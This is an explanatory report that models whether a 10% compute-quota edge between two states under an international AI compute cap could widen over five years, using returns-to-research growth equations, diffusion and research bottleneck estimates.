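# Could a small compute advantage grow under an AI compute cap?

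## What a compute quota limits and why a small edge might grow

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the processing power that states or firms may hold or use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). So far such caps are only proposals, usually drafted with the United States and China in mind. Advocates want more time to learn how to make AI systems safe, because they fear the systems will outgrow human control first. They propose limiting processing power because AI depends on it and inspectors could plausibly count it.

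Suppose two states sign a five-year cap that gives one a quota of 110 units of compute and the other 100, perhaps because the first had more data centres when the talks began and would not scrap them all. Both keep using the AI models that the agreement permits, which write code, propose experiments, help engineers lay out new chips and do a growing share of ordinary paid work. If these models also help researchers build better models, the small difference in quotas might lead to a large difference in AI capability. The state with 110 units might improve its AI slightly faster each year, use the improvement to go faster still, and end the five years far ahead, even if both states complied with the cap.

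### What the cap counts

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) defines compute as the processing power needed to train or run an AI model, and distinguishes two measures of it with confusingly similar names. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the individual calculations in a training run. FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. Regulatory proposals often include a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run or 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOPS, its full speed, would reach the training-run ceiling in about 28 hours.

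AI companies use compute for three kinds of work: training, inference and experiments. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using very large amounts of data, until the model performs well. Inference is running a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to do research. Experiments are the mostly smaller runs and tests that researchers use to find out which ideas deserve a large run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research and synthetic data (training material generated by models). Inference cost a further $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. These figures cover one company in one year,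 but Epoch AI has since reported that other laboratories also put most of this spending into research and experiments.

The effect of an agreement depends heavily on what it limits. The simplest rule caps the size of any single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, among other restrictions. The same ceiling would apply to everyone, so no state would have an advantage in the size of run it was allowed. On its own, however, the ceiling would leave most experiments unrestricted. A state with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments under it, so the agreement would not limit the compute ratio that matters for research.

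A compute quota, in the strict sense, limits a total, such as the stock of chips, the operations those chips perform in a year, or the electricity they draw. If inspectors only count chips, a state can replace each old chip with a faster one and stay within its quota. Drafters can prevent this by counting in "H100-equivalents", or multiples of the processing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Under a limit on electricity, a state can gain an advantage by designing chips that do more work per watt. A limit on operations removes that advantage, but someone then has to meter the chips.

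None of these totals limits the quality of the algorithms. A fixed amount of compute yields a more capable model each year as training methods improve. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise thresholds regularly, and Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their ceiling to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

A quota also leaves each state free to decide how much of its compute goes to research. If the 110-unit state devotes a fifth of its compute to research, it uses 22 units, and the 100-unit state can match it by devoting 22 per cent instead of 20. The smaller state would serve fewer customers as a result, but the adjustment is small, and differences in how states divide their compute can easily cancel a ten per cent edge in the total. A rule fixing the split would remove that freedom. In an interview published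 by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested such a rule for domestic use, with 80 per cent of compute for customers and 20 per cent for research and development as the example. If a treaty between the two states imposed the same rule, their research quotas would be 22 and 20 units, and the smaller state would have no lawful way to compensate.

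### Three channels

The first way the edge could grow is through algorithmic research. Models help researchers find methods that get more capability from the same number of operations, the improved models help more, and the cycle repeats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that because of this loop "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage"; the remark appears in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A lack of compute might stop the loop, because research requires experiments that use compute, and under a cap the amount of compute stays fixed however capable the models become.

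Chip design is the second channel, and its effect depends almost entirely on what the quota measures. If the quota limits electricity or the number of chips, a better design directly yields more operations. If it limits operations, a better design adds no compute while the agreement lasts, but it could still matter afterwards, since a state that had spent five years improving its designs would be ready to build on the day the cap ended. Kokotajlo has a related worry, that hardware piles up while a deal is in force. He told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal then failed, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times the compute and go correspondingly faster.

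The third channel is the wider economy. Permitted models do paid work, and the proceeds go into power stations, factories and laboratories, some of which serve AI in turn. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising nations pulled away from the rest. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an initial advantage widens only if growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, one that starts eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size. Forethought considers such a speed-up plausible once AI can do both mental and physical work, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

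*Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay by a contributor to one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, gives a much-simplified version of the economic fear. If the United States grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times the size of China's after ten years. The arithmetic is right if the two start level, but the result depends entirely on the difference in growth rates, and the example doesn't explain why a modest edge in compute would produce a difference that large. If the rates were 110 and 100 per cent, the ratio would be about 1.6 after ten years and about 1.3 after five, the length of the imagined cap.

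The channels also don't have to operate together. *Decisive Economic Advantage* summarises a model of a leader and a follower who compete in AI capability, economic use of AI and compute infrastructure. Its author ran 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted the cases in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's and was still pulling away. About 96 per cent of those cases involved AI that improved AI. In 82 runs the leader reached that point by accumulation alone, nearly always because it reinvested its AI income in more computing hardware. The author presents these as structural results, not calibrated forecasts. The accumulation result applies less to a capped world, because a quota forbids reinvestment in ever more compute.

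### An edge every year and a lead on the first day

Discussions of the subject often conflate a quota edge, which gives a state more compute every year, with an initial lead, which gives it better models on the first day of the cap. The same state may well have both, but they behave quite differently and need to be analyzed separately.

Suppose that AI progress comes in equal steps, that ten units of compute produce one step a year, that neither state copies the other, and that better models don't speed up research. If two states start level with quotas of 110 and 100 units, they will have taken 55 and 50 steps after five years. If both have quotas of 100 units but one starts five steps ahead, they will also be at 55 and 50 after five years, and an observer who saw only those totals could not tell which agreement had produced them. In the sixth year, the gap stays at five steps under the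 equal quotas but widens to six under the unequal ones, and it keeps widening by one step a year for as long as those quotas stand.

At the end of the five years, the 100-unit state is about five and a half months behind its rival, because it needs 1.1 years to accumulate the research compute that its rival accumulates in one. This lag is the same for any relation between accumulated compute and progress, even if the steps are unequal, as long as AI does not speed up the research itself.

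Once AI speeds up research, an initial lead can also grow even without a larger quota, because the state with better models starts with better research assistants. Whether the lead grows depends on how much the better models help and how quickly further discoveries get harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and seven other economists, analyses simple models of this acceleration.

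Copying tends to narrow a lead. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, most advances by one country quickly reach the other through ordinary diffusion or theft. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories and favours tight controls on chip exports, attributes their near-parity partly to talent, but also to loopholes in those controls and to large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Forethought adds that an announcement alone can reveal a lot. When OpenAI presented its model o1 with a graph of performance against the compute spent on each answer, it made systems of that type much easier to reproduce.

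Diffusion erodes an initial lead because the follower can gradually copy a fixed stock of knowledge. A larger quota provides a new advantage each year, so copying only limits how large the gap can get. If the 100-unit state could reproduce every advance within six months, it would never be more than six months behind. But in the example without feedback, the gap is still just under six months after five years, so copying at that speed would make little difference. It would matter a great deal if feedback were strong.

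### Who expects the gap to grow

The clearest statement of the fear comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes the scenario's explanation of why China would sign: in 2029 the United States has a significant lead in capabilities and a significant advantage in compute, which "will compound the lead". The explanation thus includes both an initial lead and a yearly edge, with the edge adding to the lead. *Introducing Plan A* concludes that an enforced tie would suit China, because China is losing.

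The passage, though, describes an open race in the year before a deal, with no quotas and with AI on the verge of automating its own development. The fear carries over to the 110-to-100 agreement only if the models still permitted are good enough, and the research still permitted is free enough, for the feedback loop to continue. The previous scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, also gives some reason for caution. In it, the group held that the contest "all comes down to compute", and had China, short of advanced chips, trail the United States by three to six months through 2028. China never closes that gap, but the gap stays within the same narrow range for several years.

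The critic doubts that China will fall behind, or that its leaders will think it is falling behind. The American lead in models, which the critic puts at perhaps eight months, might grow or shrink, and China leads in batteries, power plants, electricity, industrial and humanoid robots, older types of semiconductor and much else. If that is right, the channels need not all favour the same state. A country with the smaller compute quota and the larger industrial base might lose ground in algorithms and gain it in the economy. Kokotajlo conceded in his reply that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States might then want a deal more, since the party that is falling behind generally has the better reason to sign.

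Even if the American and Chinese governments agreed about the danger, they would still disagree about the ratio of their compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a deal which preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment", while one that let China catch up would probably be unacceptable in Washington. He is discussing a large advantage. A 10% advantage would be easier to accept if both governments believed it would stay at 10% for five years.

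Negotiators who worry that a small compute advantage could grow have three obvious remedies. A short term binds the parties for only a year or two, which leaves a gap little time to grow before they bargain again. A sunset clause ends a particular limit, or the whole treaty, on a set date unless the parties renew it. Rebalancing keeps the agreement in force but revises the quotas on a schedule, so that a ratio of 110 to 100 might become 105 to 100 in the third year. Rebalancing reduces the quota advantage directly, but each side keeps any algorithms it has already discovered. When a limit expires, the state that is ahead is freed from it as well as the one that is behind.

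## Growth models of two rivals under a cap

Economists who study how AI might speed up its own development usually begin with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour. By one simple measure, the compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

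The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

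Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so steady growth needs more and more researchers. Older industries, from farming to semiconductors, have roughly followed this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for cases where the growth rate instead rises with A while outside inputs, such as human labour and compute, stay the same. This requires a 1% rise in A to raise dA/dt by more than 1%. In Jones's equation, it raises dA/dt by only (1 − β)%, which is never enough.

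The two exponents matter mostly through their ratio, r = λ/β, which is called the returns to research. If research effort grows steadily, A doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort.

### Compute as the only research input

To apply the equation to a quota, suppose first that research consists entirely of experiments and that only compute limits them. Then C, the compute a state devotes to research, takes the place of L, and a constant k stands for how productive that compute is:

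dA/dt = k · C^λ · A^(1−β)

(Cunningham and colleagues use the letter C for the capabilities of AI models. Here it always means compute.) Since C is constant under the cap, moving the powers of A to the left-hand side and adding up over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + β · k · C^λ · t

where A₀ is the starting efficiency and t is the time since the cap began. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same expression for research effort that varies over time.

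Now write this out for a leader with quota C₁ and a follower with quota C₂, and divide one by the other. The starting terms stay constant while the others keep growing, so after long enough they hardly matter. If both states are equally good at research, β, k and t cancel, and the ratio of A₁^β to A₂^β approaches the ratio of C₁^λ to C₂^λ. Taking the β-th root leaves

A₁/A₂ → (C₁/C₂)^(λ/β) = (C₁/C₂)^r

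With quotas of 110 and 100 units, the ratio of efficiencies settles at about 1.05 if r is 0.5, 1.10 if r is 1 and 1.21 if r is 2. High returns to research can therefore increase the edge somewhat even without feedback, but the ratio stops growing.

### When AI does the research

Suppose instead that AI models do all the research. The number of AI researchers a state can run depends on its compute and on how efficiently the models use it, so L becomes A · C. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is more an explosion of labour than of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards this model as a lower bound on what could happen.

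Tadepalli has a different objection, that many weaker researchers cannot always replace a strong one. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

With that reservation, putting A · C in place of L gives

dA/dt = k · (A · C)^λ · A^(1−β) = k · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

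and a growth rate of k · C^λ · A^(λ−β). A rise in A now has two opposite effects on growth. It enlarges the AI workforce, which speeds research up (the λ in the exponent), and it uses up the easier ideas, which slows research down (the β). Progress accelerates by itself if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. Published central estimates of r lie between about 0.8 and 4, on both sides of that threshold.

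The letter r has several meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, define it as λ times the weight of intellectual work (as opposed to experiments) in research, divided by β. The threshold is 1 under each definition.

Compute (C) does not appear in the condition. More compute speeds up research by a factor of C^λ but does not change the returns to research, so in this model a 10% compute advantage could not lift one state above the threshold while its rival stayed below. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with different equations. In its model, more research effort makes capability advance faster but does not by itself move the threshold.

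### Below, at and above the threshold

If r is below 1, the equation can be solved as before, with β − λ where β used to be:

A^(β−λ) = A₀^(β−λ) + (β−λ) · k · C^λ · t

The starting terms again lose their importance, and the ratio of efficiencies approaches (C₁/C₂)^(λ/(β−λ)). Dividing the top and bottom of that exponent by β turns it into r/(1−r):

A₁/A₂ → (C₁/C₂)^(r/(1−r))

A 10% edge in compute then eventually makes the leader's models 1.10 times as efficient as its rival's if r is 0.5, 1.46 times if r is 0.8 and 2.36 times if r is 0.9. Without feedback, the ratios are 1.05, 1.08 and 1.09. So feedback that is too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make a small edge much larger, but only if r is fairly close to 1. The leader also has 10% more compute to run its models on, so with feedback its AI workforce would end up 1.21, 1.61 or 2.59 times as large as its rival's.

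At exactly r = 1 the two effects of A cancel. Each state's efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate, g = k · C^λ, and the leader's rate is higher by a factor of (C₁/C₂)^λ. The ratio between them therefore grows exponentially too:

A₁/A₂ = (starting ratio) · e^((g₁−g₂)t)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the follower's efficiency triples every year, which is the rate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. The follower's growth rate is then the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.099 a year, and the leader's is 1.049 times that, or 1.152. The difference of 0.0536 a year adds up to 0.268 over five years. If the two states began with equal efficiency, the leader's would end at e^0.268, or about 1.31, times the follower's.

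If r is above 1, the exponent changes sign and the solution becomes

A^(−(λ−β)) = A₀^(−(λ−β)) − (λ−β) · k · C^λ · t

The right-hand side shrinks to zero on a definite date, and on that date A is infinite. Ord illustrates this with an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles in two years, and the faster machines then allow the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The equation must have stopped describing the world by that date.

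The leader is first to reach the singularity, the point where efficiency in the model becomes infinite. The time to reach it is inversely proportional to C^λ, so the leader needs (C₂/C₁)^λ of the follower's time. If the follower is due in five years, a leader with a 10% edge arrives about 2.8 months earlier if λ is 0.5 and about 5.5 months earlier if λ is 1. As the leader approaches the singularity, the ratio of its efficiency to the follower's grows without limit. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this kind of outcome when they write that, in a self-sustaining acceleration, even small gaps in technical skill between AI companies could turn into large gaps in power. They raise the same worry about states.

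### The lag in months

The figures of 2.8 and 5.5 months hold for any value of r, not only above the threshold. In all these equations, compute only multiplies the speed of progress by C^λ. Two states that start with equal efficiency therefore pass through the same efficiency levels, but the leader does so faster. With a 10% compute advantage and λ = 0.5, the leader moves 1.049 times as fast. After 60 months, the follower is where the leader was at 57.2 months, and it will reach the leader's current level at 62.9 months.

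*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also models a leader and a follower, calls these two intervals the calendar lag and the catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, here 2.8 months. The catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead, here 2.9 months. If λ is 1, the calendar lag is 5.5 months and the catch-up time is 6 months. The earlier example of two states without research feedback produced the same 5.5-month lag, and adding feedback of this form does not lengthen it.

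Feedback changes how much the lag matters. A state that is 2.8 months behind has almost the same algorithms as its rival if efficiency takes two years to double, but it is about six doublings behind if efficiency doubles every two weeks.

Suppose both states have equal quotas and one starts eight months ahead, which is roughly where one critic of *AI 2040* put the American lead in models. Both follow the same equation at the same speed, so unless the follower copies the leader, the leader stays exactly eight months ahead for as long as the cap lasts. The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's depends on r. Assume that λ is 0.5 and that the follower's efficiency is growing threefold a year when the cap begins. If r is 0.5, the ratio starts at 1.87 and shrinks to 1.21 after five years, because progress slows and eight months of it makes less difference. If r is 1, the ratio stays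 at 2.08. If r is 1.2, it grows from 2.13 to 4.19 over the same five years. This last case is the research counterpart of Forethought's argument about accelerating economies.

At r = 1, the eight-month lead makes the leader's algorithms 2.08 times as efficient on the first day, and five years of a 10% edge in compute multiply that ratio by 1.31, to 2.72. On these assumptions, most of the gap at the end of the cap would already have existed when the parties signed. A negotiator for the weaker state who fought hard over the last few points of the quota might be focusing on the smaller problem, at least if the states could not copy from each other.

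### How much of the gap appears within five years

Below r = 1 the settled ratios say where the gap is heading, but a five-year cap may end long before it gets there. If both states start level, and g is the follower's growth rate at the start, the ratio at time t is

A₁/A₂ = [(1 + m·g·s·t) / (1 + m·g·t)]^(1/m)

with m = β − λ and s = (C₁/C₂)^λ. The table applies this and the corresponding formulas for higher r to a 10% edge, with the follower again starting at the threefold rate.

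| r | Ratio in the long run | After five years, λ = 0.5 | After five years, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.46 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| 1 | grows without limit | 1.31 | 1.73 |
| 1.2 | infinite in finite time | 1.66 | infinite |

The closer r is to 1 from below, the larger the eventual ratio and the longer it takes to appear. If λ is 0.5 and r is 0.9, the ratio eventually settles at 2.36, but it would take about 16 years to reach 1.54, which is halfway there on a logarithmic scale. Reaching the halfway point to the eventual ratio takes about seven years if r is 0.8 and less than two if r is 0.5. The long-run difference between r = 0.9 and r = 1 is enormous, because the ratio never settles if r is 1. After five years, however, the ratio would be 1.23 if r is 0.9 and 1.31 if r is 1, and the parties to an agreement would probably be unable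 to detect the difference.

Above the threshold, the result depends heavily on λ. If r is 1.2 and λ is 0.5, the leader takes more than ten years to reach infinity, and the five-year ratio is a moderate 1.66. If λ is 1 instead, the leader reaches infinity about two weeks before the cap expires. Davidson and Houlden assume 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence about the true value.

Crossing the threshold would not necessarily make progress explosive immediately. At Davidson and Houlden's central values, software would have to double twenty times, about a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled, even if the returns to research never declined.

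The ratio also depends on how fast software improves at the start. Davidson and Houlden's central guess is that full automation of AI research would make software progress eight times as fast. If the follower's starting growth rate were eight times the one in the table, and λ were 0.5, the five-year ratio would be 1.38 instead of 1.17 at r = 0.8, and about 8.5 instead of 1.31 at r = 1. The 8.5 is hard to believe, because the follower's efficiency would have increased by 19 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson and Houlden estimate that only 6 to 16 are available after full automation, though they admit this involves a fair amount of guesswork. A year or two of such growth is much easier to believe, and after one year at r = 1 the ratio would be about 1.54.

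Research also needs compute for experiments, which the equation with A · C omits. Davidson and Houlden give intellectual work an exponent α and experiments an exponent 1 − α. Better algorithms then help only with intellectual work, while a larger quota lets a state run both more AI researchers and more experiments. For two rivals, the long-run ratio becomes (C₁/C₂)^(λ/(β−αλ)). If α is 0.5 and r, as they define it, is 0.8, a 10% compute edge leads to a long-run ratio of 2.14 instead of 1.46. The ratio again approaches this limit slowly, reaching 1.22 after five years if λ is 0.5. The lag in months does not change.

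### Adding diffusion

So far the follower has had to discover everything for itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds diffusion by letting the follower close a fraction δ (delta) of the remaining gap each month, on top of its own research. Applied to algorithmic efficiency at r = 1, and counting in years, this gives

dA₂/dt = g₂ · A₂ + δ · (A₁ − A₂)

The leader still grows at g₁. If R is the ratio A₁/A₂, then the follower's growth rate is g₂ + δ(R − 1), and the ratio grows at the difference between the two rates:

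growth rate of R = g₁ − g₂ − δ · (R − 1)

When the states are level there is nothing to copy, and the leader pulls away at g₁ − g₂. As the gap widens, copying brings in more. The ratio stops growing when the two effects balance:

R = 1 + (g₁ − g₂)/δ

With copying, the same 10% edge at r = 1 produces a gap that levels off instead of widening forever. If λ is 0.5 and the follower's own research triples its efficiency each year, g₁ − g₂ is 0.0536. If copying alone would halve any gap within a year, δ is 0.69 and the ratio settles at 1.08. If δ is 0.1, copying removes roughly a tenth of the gap in a year, and the ratio eventually settles at 1.54 but reaches only 1.23 after five years.

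The starting ratio does not appear in the formula, so copying eventually erases an initial lead. The eight-month lead that gave a ratio of 2.08 would give only 1.09 after five years if δ is 0.69, and nearly all of the remaining gap would come from the difference in quotas. Without copying, a negotiator for the weaker state should worry mainly about the initial lead. Fast copying makes the quota the larger concern, though both effects are then small.

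For other values of r, the balance shifts during the cap. If r is below 1, both growth rates decline towards zero and so does the difference between them, so even slow copying eventually brings the ratio back to 1. If r is above 1, the difference in growth rates keeps rising, so no constant rate of copying can hold the ratio down indefinitely. How long copying could keep the gap small then depends on how soon growth speeds up sharply.

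δ might also change over time. A reader's comment on the online version of Forethought's essay argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems had replaced human researchers, because nobody with the important knowledge would be left to bribe or hire away, and stopping AI systems from leaking would be easier than stopping a whole industry of people. The commenter gives no data for this judgement, but it suggests that copying might become less effective at about the time research feedback becomes strong, which would hurt the follower. At r = 1, a fall in δ from 0.69 to 0.1 would raise the settled ratio from 1.08 to 1.54 with no change in the quotas.

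### Limits, changing returns and separate firms

Algorithms cannot improve forever. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best performance that current kinds of algorithm can achieve on a given amount of compute. If both states faced the same ceiling on A, the leader would reach it a few months earlier, and the follower would then catch up. The ratio of their efficiencies would rise, peak while progress was fastest, and fall back to 1, leaving the leader with only its extra chips. The temporary lead may still matter if the leader could use it to do something irreversible.

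Ord also argues that progress would probably not become infinitely fast on the way. Each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time, and a singularity is possible only if that time shrinks towards zero. The generation time might be seconds for the software that directs an AI agent, months for a better way to train models, and decades for a new chipmaking technology. If it has a minimum, growth could speed up for a while and then settle at a very fast exponential rate. Two rivals would then resemble the r = 1 case, with the ratio between them growing steadily. If that minimum did not depend on compute, the leader's advantage would also weaken, because extra chips would not help it finish a round sooner.

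Human researchers are another input that a compute quota does not control. In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks still need people, and AI progress can keep accelerating only if efficiency rises fast enough to keep enlarging the AI workforce and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. If only the second condition fails, the remaining human tasks eventually limit the pace of progress. A compute edge would then matter less and less between two states with equally many human researchers. In the same model, a state with fewer chips and more researchers could have the advantage.

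The equations also treat λ and β as constant. Davidson and Houlden instead subtract a little from r each time software doubles, so r may start above 1 and later drop below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can only become twice as fast. If a cap expired during such a spurt, the gap would be near its widest, but under a longer cap it might narrow again. Returns can also rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each step in capability now adds more to research than it used to, so feedback that was weak when a state signed could be strong two years later.

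Some algorithms help only at large scale. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider a formula in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the compute available for training, and capability then levels off at the square of that compute. Under this formula, a 10% edge in compute would lead to a 21% advantage in capability and no more. They add that researchers facing a lasting limit on compute might look for algorithms that work well at small scale, which would make the limit on capability less firm than the formula suggests.

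Finally, a state's quota usually belongs to several firms. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives each laboratory its own feedback strength and adds links to represent what laboratories learn from each other. In one of its scenarios, with closed laboratories and little exchange, the leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold and the other two are below it. Under the equations above, if the state with 110 units split them equally among three firms that shared nothing, each firm would have about 37, and with λ at 0.5 it would advance at about 0.6 times the speed of a rival state that pooled its 100. One firm would need 100 of the 110 units to keep pace. Real firms learn from each other through publication and hiring, so the slowdown would be smaller. Even so, the way a state organises its laboratories could easily matter more than a 10% advantage in compute, and a government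 with a smaller quota might make up for it by merging its laboratories.

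## Statistical estimates of how strongly AI progress feeds itself

In the growth equations, a 10% compute advantage held for five years can leave two rivals almost level or infinitely far apart. The outcome depends mainly on the returns to research, r, and on how much research depends on compute for experiments. Nobody can observe either directly, so economists infer them from how fast algorithms have improved and how many researchers and chips that took.

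### Returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of a technology with the growth of the research behind it. If efficiency doubles every year while cumulative research doubles every two years, r is 2. A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues provides the evidence that older industries need ever more researchers. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI studied software in 2024. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, draws much of its evidence from their results.

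For computer vision, the Epoch AI team measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Their central estimate of r was 1.4, meaning that doubling cumulative research made training about 2.6 times as efficient. The table gives their central estimates for five fields, and what each would mean for a 10% compute edge if the same r held for AI research under a cap. The last column uses the equations of the previous section. It assumes that AI does all the research, that the rivals start level and don't copy each other, that λ is 0.5, and that the follower's efficiency initially grows threefold a year.

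| Field | Central estimate of r | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.17 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 | 1.43 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | infinite after 4.6 years |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions are compatible | 3.5 | infinite after 2.4 years |

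The uncertainty within one field is nearly as large as the spread between fields. For computer vision, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimate are 0.8 and 2.4. At 0.8, the leader would be 17% ahead after five years. At 2.4, its efficiency would become infinite in just under three years.

Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise particular caution with this estimate. One reason for caution is that most professional programmers are not trying to improve these algorithms.

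They then adjust the estimates by judgement. The combination of better training algorithms and later improvements, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular use), might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their adjusted best guess for r is a range of roughly 1 to 4, with no central value.

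That range describes a period when the stock of chips was growing fast. With hardware fixed, as it would be under a cap on operations, Eth and Davidson lower it to about 0.5 to 2. One reason is that researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and a cap would keep hardware from reaching new scales. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer brings large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute, so crediting the whole gain to software leads to an overestimate of r.

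The same paper points out that existing estimates for AI concern the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a state can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both.

The range of 0.5 to 2 for r is almost useless for forecasting the gap between the two states with 110 and 100 units. At r = 0.5, the leader's algorithms would be 1.07 times as efficient as the follower's after five years. At r = 2, the leader's efficiency would become infinite after about three and a half years, about two months before the follower's. The geometric mean of the range's endpoints is 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

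### Why scarce compute can limit research

Eth and Davidson's downward adjustment is a rough allowance for the fact that experiments need compute. Tadepalli's model of AI research leaves this out, though Tadepalli acknowledges that it could hold progress back. Economists usually represent the problem with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [w · C^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is effective research effort, C is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or artificial. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute and labour. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1/(1 − ρ).

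If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough extra thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens. A kitchen with one oven soon stops gaining from more cooks. In the formula, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so only the compute term remains and F can never exceed w^(1/ρ) · C.

Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calculates this ceiling. It sets both inputs to 1 today, weights them equally and treats F as the pace of software progress. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. If ρ is −0.4, it is 0.5^(−2.5), or a little under 6 times. The next table shows how the pace approaches those limits.

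| Research labour, as a multiple of today's | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The value of −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it because it had no better estimate. Davidson has heard that estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. All of these ceilings would be lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, the speed of progress is the square root of F, so a ceiling of 32 falls to about 5.7.

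Two rivals under a cap would each have a ceiling proportional to their research compute, so the leader's would be 10% higher. As they approached their ceilings, better AI would stop speeding up research, and they would be back in the case where compute is the only research input. The ratio of their efficiencies would then settle at 1.1^r, or 1.10 if r is 1.

If λ is 0.5, the lag would still be 2.8 months after five years, because under this function increasing both inputs by 10% increases effort by 10%. But less progress would happen in those months.

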